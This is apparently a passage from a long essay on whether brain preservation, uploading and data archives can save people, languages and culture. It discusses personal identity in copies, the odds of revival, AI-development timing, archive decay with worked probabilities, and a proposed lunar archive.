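The argument from atoms shows only that a person can survive the gradual replacement of her matter while her body goes on working. A river also keeps its identity while its water changes, but an exact copy of the Thames dug in another country would not be the Thames. A preserved brain stops working altogether, and then somebody builds something new from a description of it. Replacing a living brain's neurons with artificial ones, one at a time, would be much closer to how the body replaces its atoms, but this can't be done once the brain has been preserved with glutaraldehyde.

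Copying makes the problem more acute. The same scan can produce two emulations, and if one lives in Lisbon and the other in Oslo, they are plainly two people. Each has an equal claim to be the woman who died, but they cannot both be her. Or suppose a future scanner does no damage. The woman gets up from the machine, meets her upload, and hears that she can now die painlessly because her pattern is safe. She would have good reason to object, because the upload is somebody else while she is alive, and it is hard to see how killing her could turn it into her.

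Parfit thought that what matters in survival is not identity but the continuity of memory, intention and character, which can hold between one person and two successors. On his view, the upload might be about as good as ordinary survival even if it is not strictly the same person. Others who think a person is a pattern compare a person to a novel, which exists in every copy. But copies of a novel stay alike, whereas the uploads in Lisbon and Oslo would soon have different friends and secrets.

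Most philosophers do not accept the pattern view's conclusion. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 54 per cent of those who answered thought that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would kill the person, and about 27 per cent thought the person would survive.

An upload might be worth having even if it is a copy. It could finish the woman's dictionary and tell her grandchildren what she was like. The Foundation also suggests that future researchers might retrieve individual memories without reviving anyone, which would make a preserved brain more like an archive. People could reasonably agree to one use and refuse the other, so anyone who stores brains should ask about both.

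### Preservation as insurance in a transition

Several recent essays on the forum LessWrong recommend brain preservation as insurance while AI develops. The Cryonics Society summarises one by the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, the first author of the survey, who has also written a book in favour of abolishing death. He argues that people rush to build powerful AI partly because they hope it will cure diseases that are killing them now. If dying people had a plausible way to reach future medicine, he says, society could develop AI more slowly. Other advocates have commercial ties to the idea. Song is selling Nectome's procedure, and the company has hired another writer to argue for it on the forum. That writer calls preservation a sensible precaution in almost any future except extinction, and a more wholesome hope for people who fear death than a race to superintelligence.

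These ties are no reason to dismiss the argument, but its strength depends on how likely revival is. The survey gives a 40 per cent chance of emulation from an ideally preserved brain. The other numbers here are invented for illustration: an even chance that the real preservation is good enough, a 90 per cent chance that storage lasts, an even chance that anybody then chooses to revive the person, and an even chance that the emulation is the same person. Multiplying all five gives 4.5 per cent.

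Preservation can be added to the version of Bostrom's model in which the best delay was about nine years. Assume that everyone who died during the wait was preserved, and that those whom preservation would save count as if they had not died. The best delay would then grow by less than five months if preservation saved 4.5 per cent of those who died, and by about four and a half years if it saved 40 per cent. So preservation could considerably reduce the loss of life from waiting, but only if it worked far better than it probably does now and reached people who die suddenly or in countries without assisted dying.

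A one-in-twenty chance may be well worth paying for when someone is about to die anyway, but offering it to healthy people in exchange for their lives is different. A civilisation that killed its members and kept their brains would be giving up living people for a small chance of something that may only resemble them.

Preserved people also have no say in what happens to them. Nectome says it will follow a client's instructions to cremate her if the world becomes too dangerous to wake up in, but this helps only while the company, or someone else who honours its promises, is there to do it.

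### How long would an archive last?

A preserved brain or a recording of a language is useless if it decays before anyone reads it. Discs and tapes fail within decades, so archivists have to keep copying digital records onto new ones. William Careri, writing in Anthropology News in 2025, contrasts digital records with physical artefacts, many of which can last for centuries with little attention.

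Intact data can also become unreadable. NASA stored early satellite data on magnetic tape, and Careri reports that the machines for playing it no longer exist. Such data can sometimes be recovered. From 2008, a small team restored some old tape drives and recovered pictures of the Moon that NASA's Lunar Orbiter spacecraft had taken in the 1960s. They succeeded because someone had kept the tapes and a few broken drives for forty years, and because people who understood the drives were still alive.

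Archivists convert files into newer formats to avoid relying on old machines. Each conversion may lose something. For example, an archived website from the early 2000s may open without its pictures or buttons. If an archive converted its files every ten years and kept 99 per cent of what mattered each time, only about 37 per cent would be left after a thousand years. Also keeping the original file prevents these losses from adding up, if somebody can still open it.

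Whole collections can also vanish at once. MySpace, once the largest social network, lost about 50 million songs while moving its data to new servers. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, later published some 490,000 of them, about 1 per cent, which survived because academics had happened to download them for a study.

The obvious protection is to make more copies. Suppose an archive has a 0.1 per cent chance of being lost in any year. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With five copies that fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90 per cent. The gain shrinks quickly if some disasters would destroy every copy together. In each row of the next table, a single copy still has a 0.1 per cent risk a year, and only the shared part changes:

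| Copies | Share of the risk that is common to all | Chance that at least one lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 37 per cent |
| Five | None | 90 per cent |
| Five | A tenth | 84 per cent |
| Five | Half | 60 per cent |
| Five | All | 37 per cent |

Replacing lost copies helps far more than adding extra ones. If archivists checked the five independent copies every ten years and replaced any that were lost, the chance of losing everything in a thousand years would fall to about one in a hundred million. Almost all the remaining danger would come from shared causes, which no number of copies protects against. With a tenth of the risk shared, even perfect upkeep would leave only about a 90 per cent chance of survival.

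Copies of stored data usually have more points of failure in common than their owners realise. Careri recommends the standard rule of three copies on two kinds of media, with one kept elsewhere, which protects well against a fire or a broken disc. But all three copies may depend on the same company's software or the same annual budget. A court could order the owner to delete them all, and an automatic backup may copy a corrupted file over a good one. The copies also depend on somebody being able to read the language, and anything the original recorder left out is missing from every copy.

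Many records have no second copy. The 2018 fire at Brazil's National Museum destroyed much of its linguistics collection, including recordings that were all that remained of languages nobody speaks any more.

*Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity's data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) proposes burying a record of humanity, with samples of human DNA, beneath the lunar surface, where it would share very few risks with other copies. A large geometric pattern of trenches or small craters would mark the site. The archive is meant for another intelligent species that might evolve on Earth after humans have died out, so it would have to last about 100 million years. To keep costs down, it could travel as extra cargo on landers already going to the Moon.

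An archive on the Moon would face no weather, wars or budget cuts, but no archivists would be there to maintain it. To have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 million years without repair, its risk of being lost could be only about one in 100 million each year. That is 100,000 times lower than the risk for the archive in the table. Its finders would also need to be able to reach the Moon and decode the data.

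The lunar archive offers good protection against a catastrophe that destroys everything on Earth, but much less against posthuman indifference. Posthumans could easily reach the archive, so it would survive only if they chose to leave it alone, and it would be useful only if they wanted to read it. They could use its DNA to restore the human species, but not anyone who had lived before, and the new humans would grow up among strangers who had learned about human families from a disc.

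### What a record cannot keep

Cohen's conservative wants to keep the particular Tintoretto, and a perfect scan would not make up for burning it. Data can preserve a text or a melody itself. It can preserve a language only in part, because a book can hold the grammar but not the community of speakers. Friendships and lines of carpenters cannot be stored either. A living person is the clearest case of something particular, unless the pattern view is right and data can preserve a person too. A civilisation would be taking an enormous risk if it ended people on that assumption. Even if the assumption were correct, a person kept only as a record would not exist until someone revived her.

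Stored data can still keep some options open. The invented society had to choose between its present life, worth 50, and an irreversible conversion that might fail. Waiting was worth 75 and converting at once was worth 60. If its archives could restore a value of *x* after a failure, converting at once would be worth 60 + 0.4*x*. That exceeds 75 only when *x* is more than 37.5, so the archives would have to restore more than three-quarters of what the society had before. A copy of every library might do this for the society's literature, but nothing that anyone can now store would do it for its people.

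A society that has made good recordings may also find it easier to stop supporting the originals. When officials have a grammar, a dictionary and 500 hours of tape, they may feel that the language is saved and stop funding its last school. The tapes are worth making, since they cost little and need no attention until someone wants them. But in Nubia the temples came through their move better than the villages did, and a civilisation that relied on archives would repeat that result far more often, keeping whatever it could describe and losing the people who knew what the description left out.
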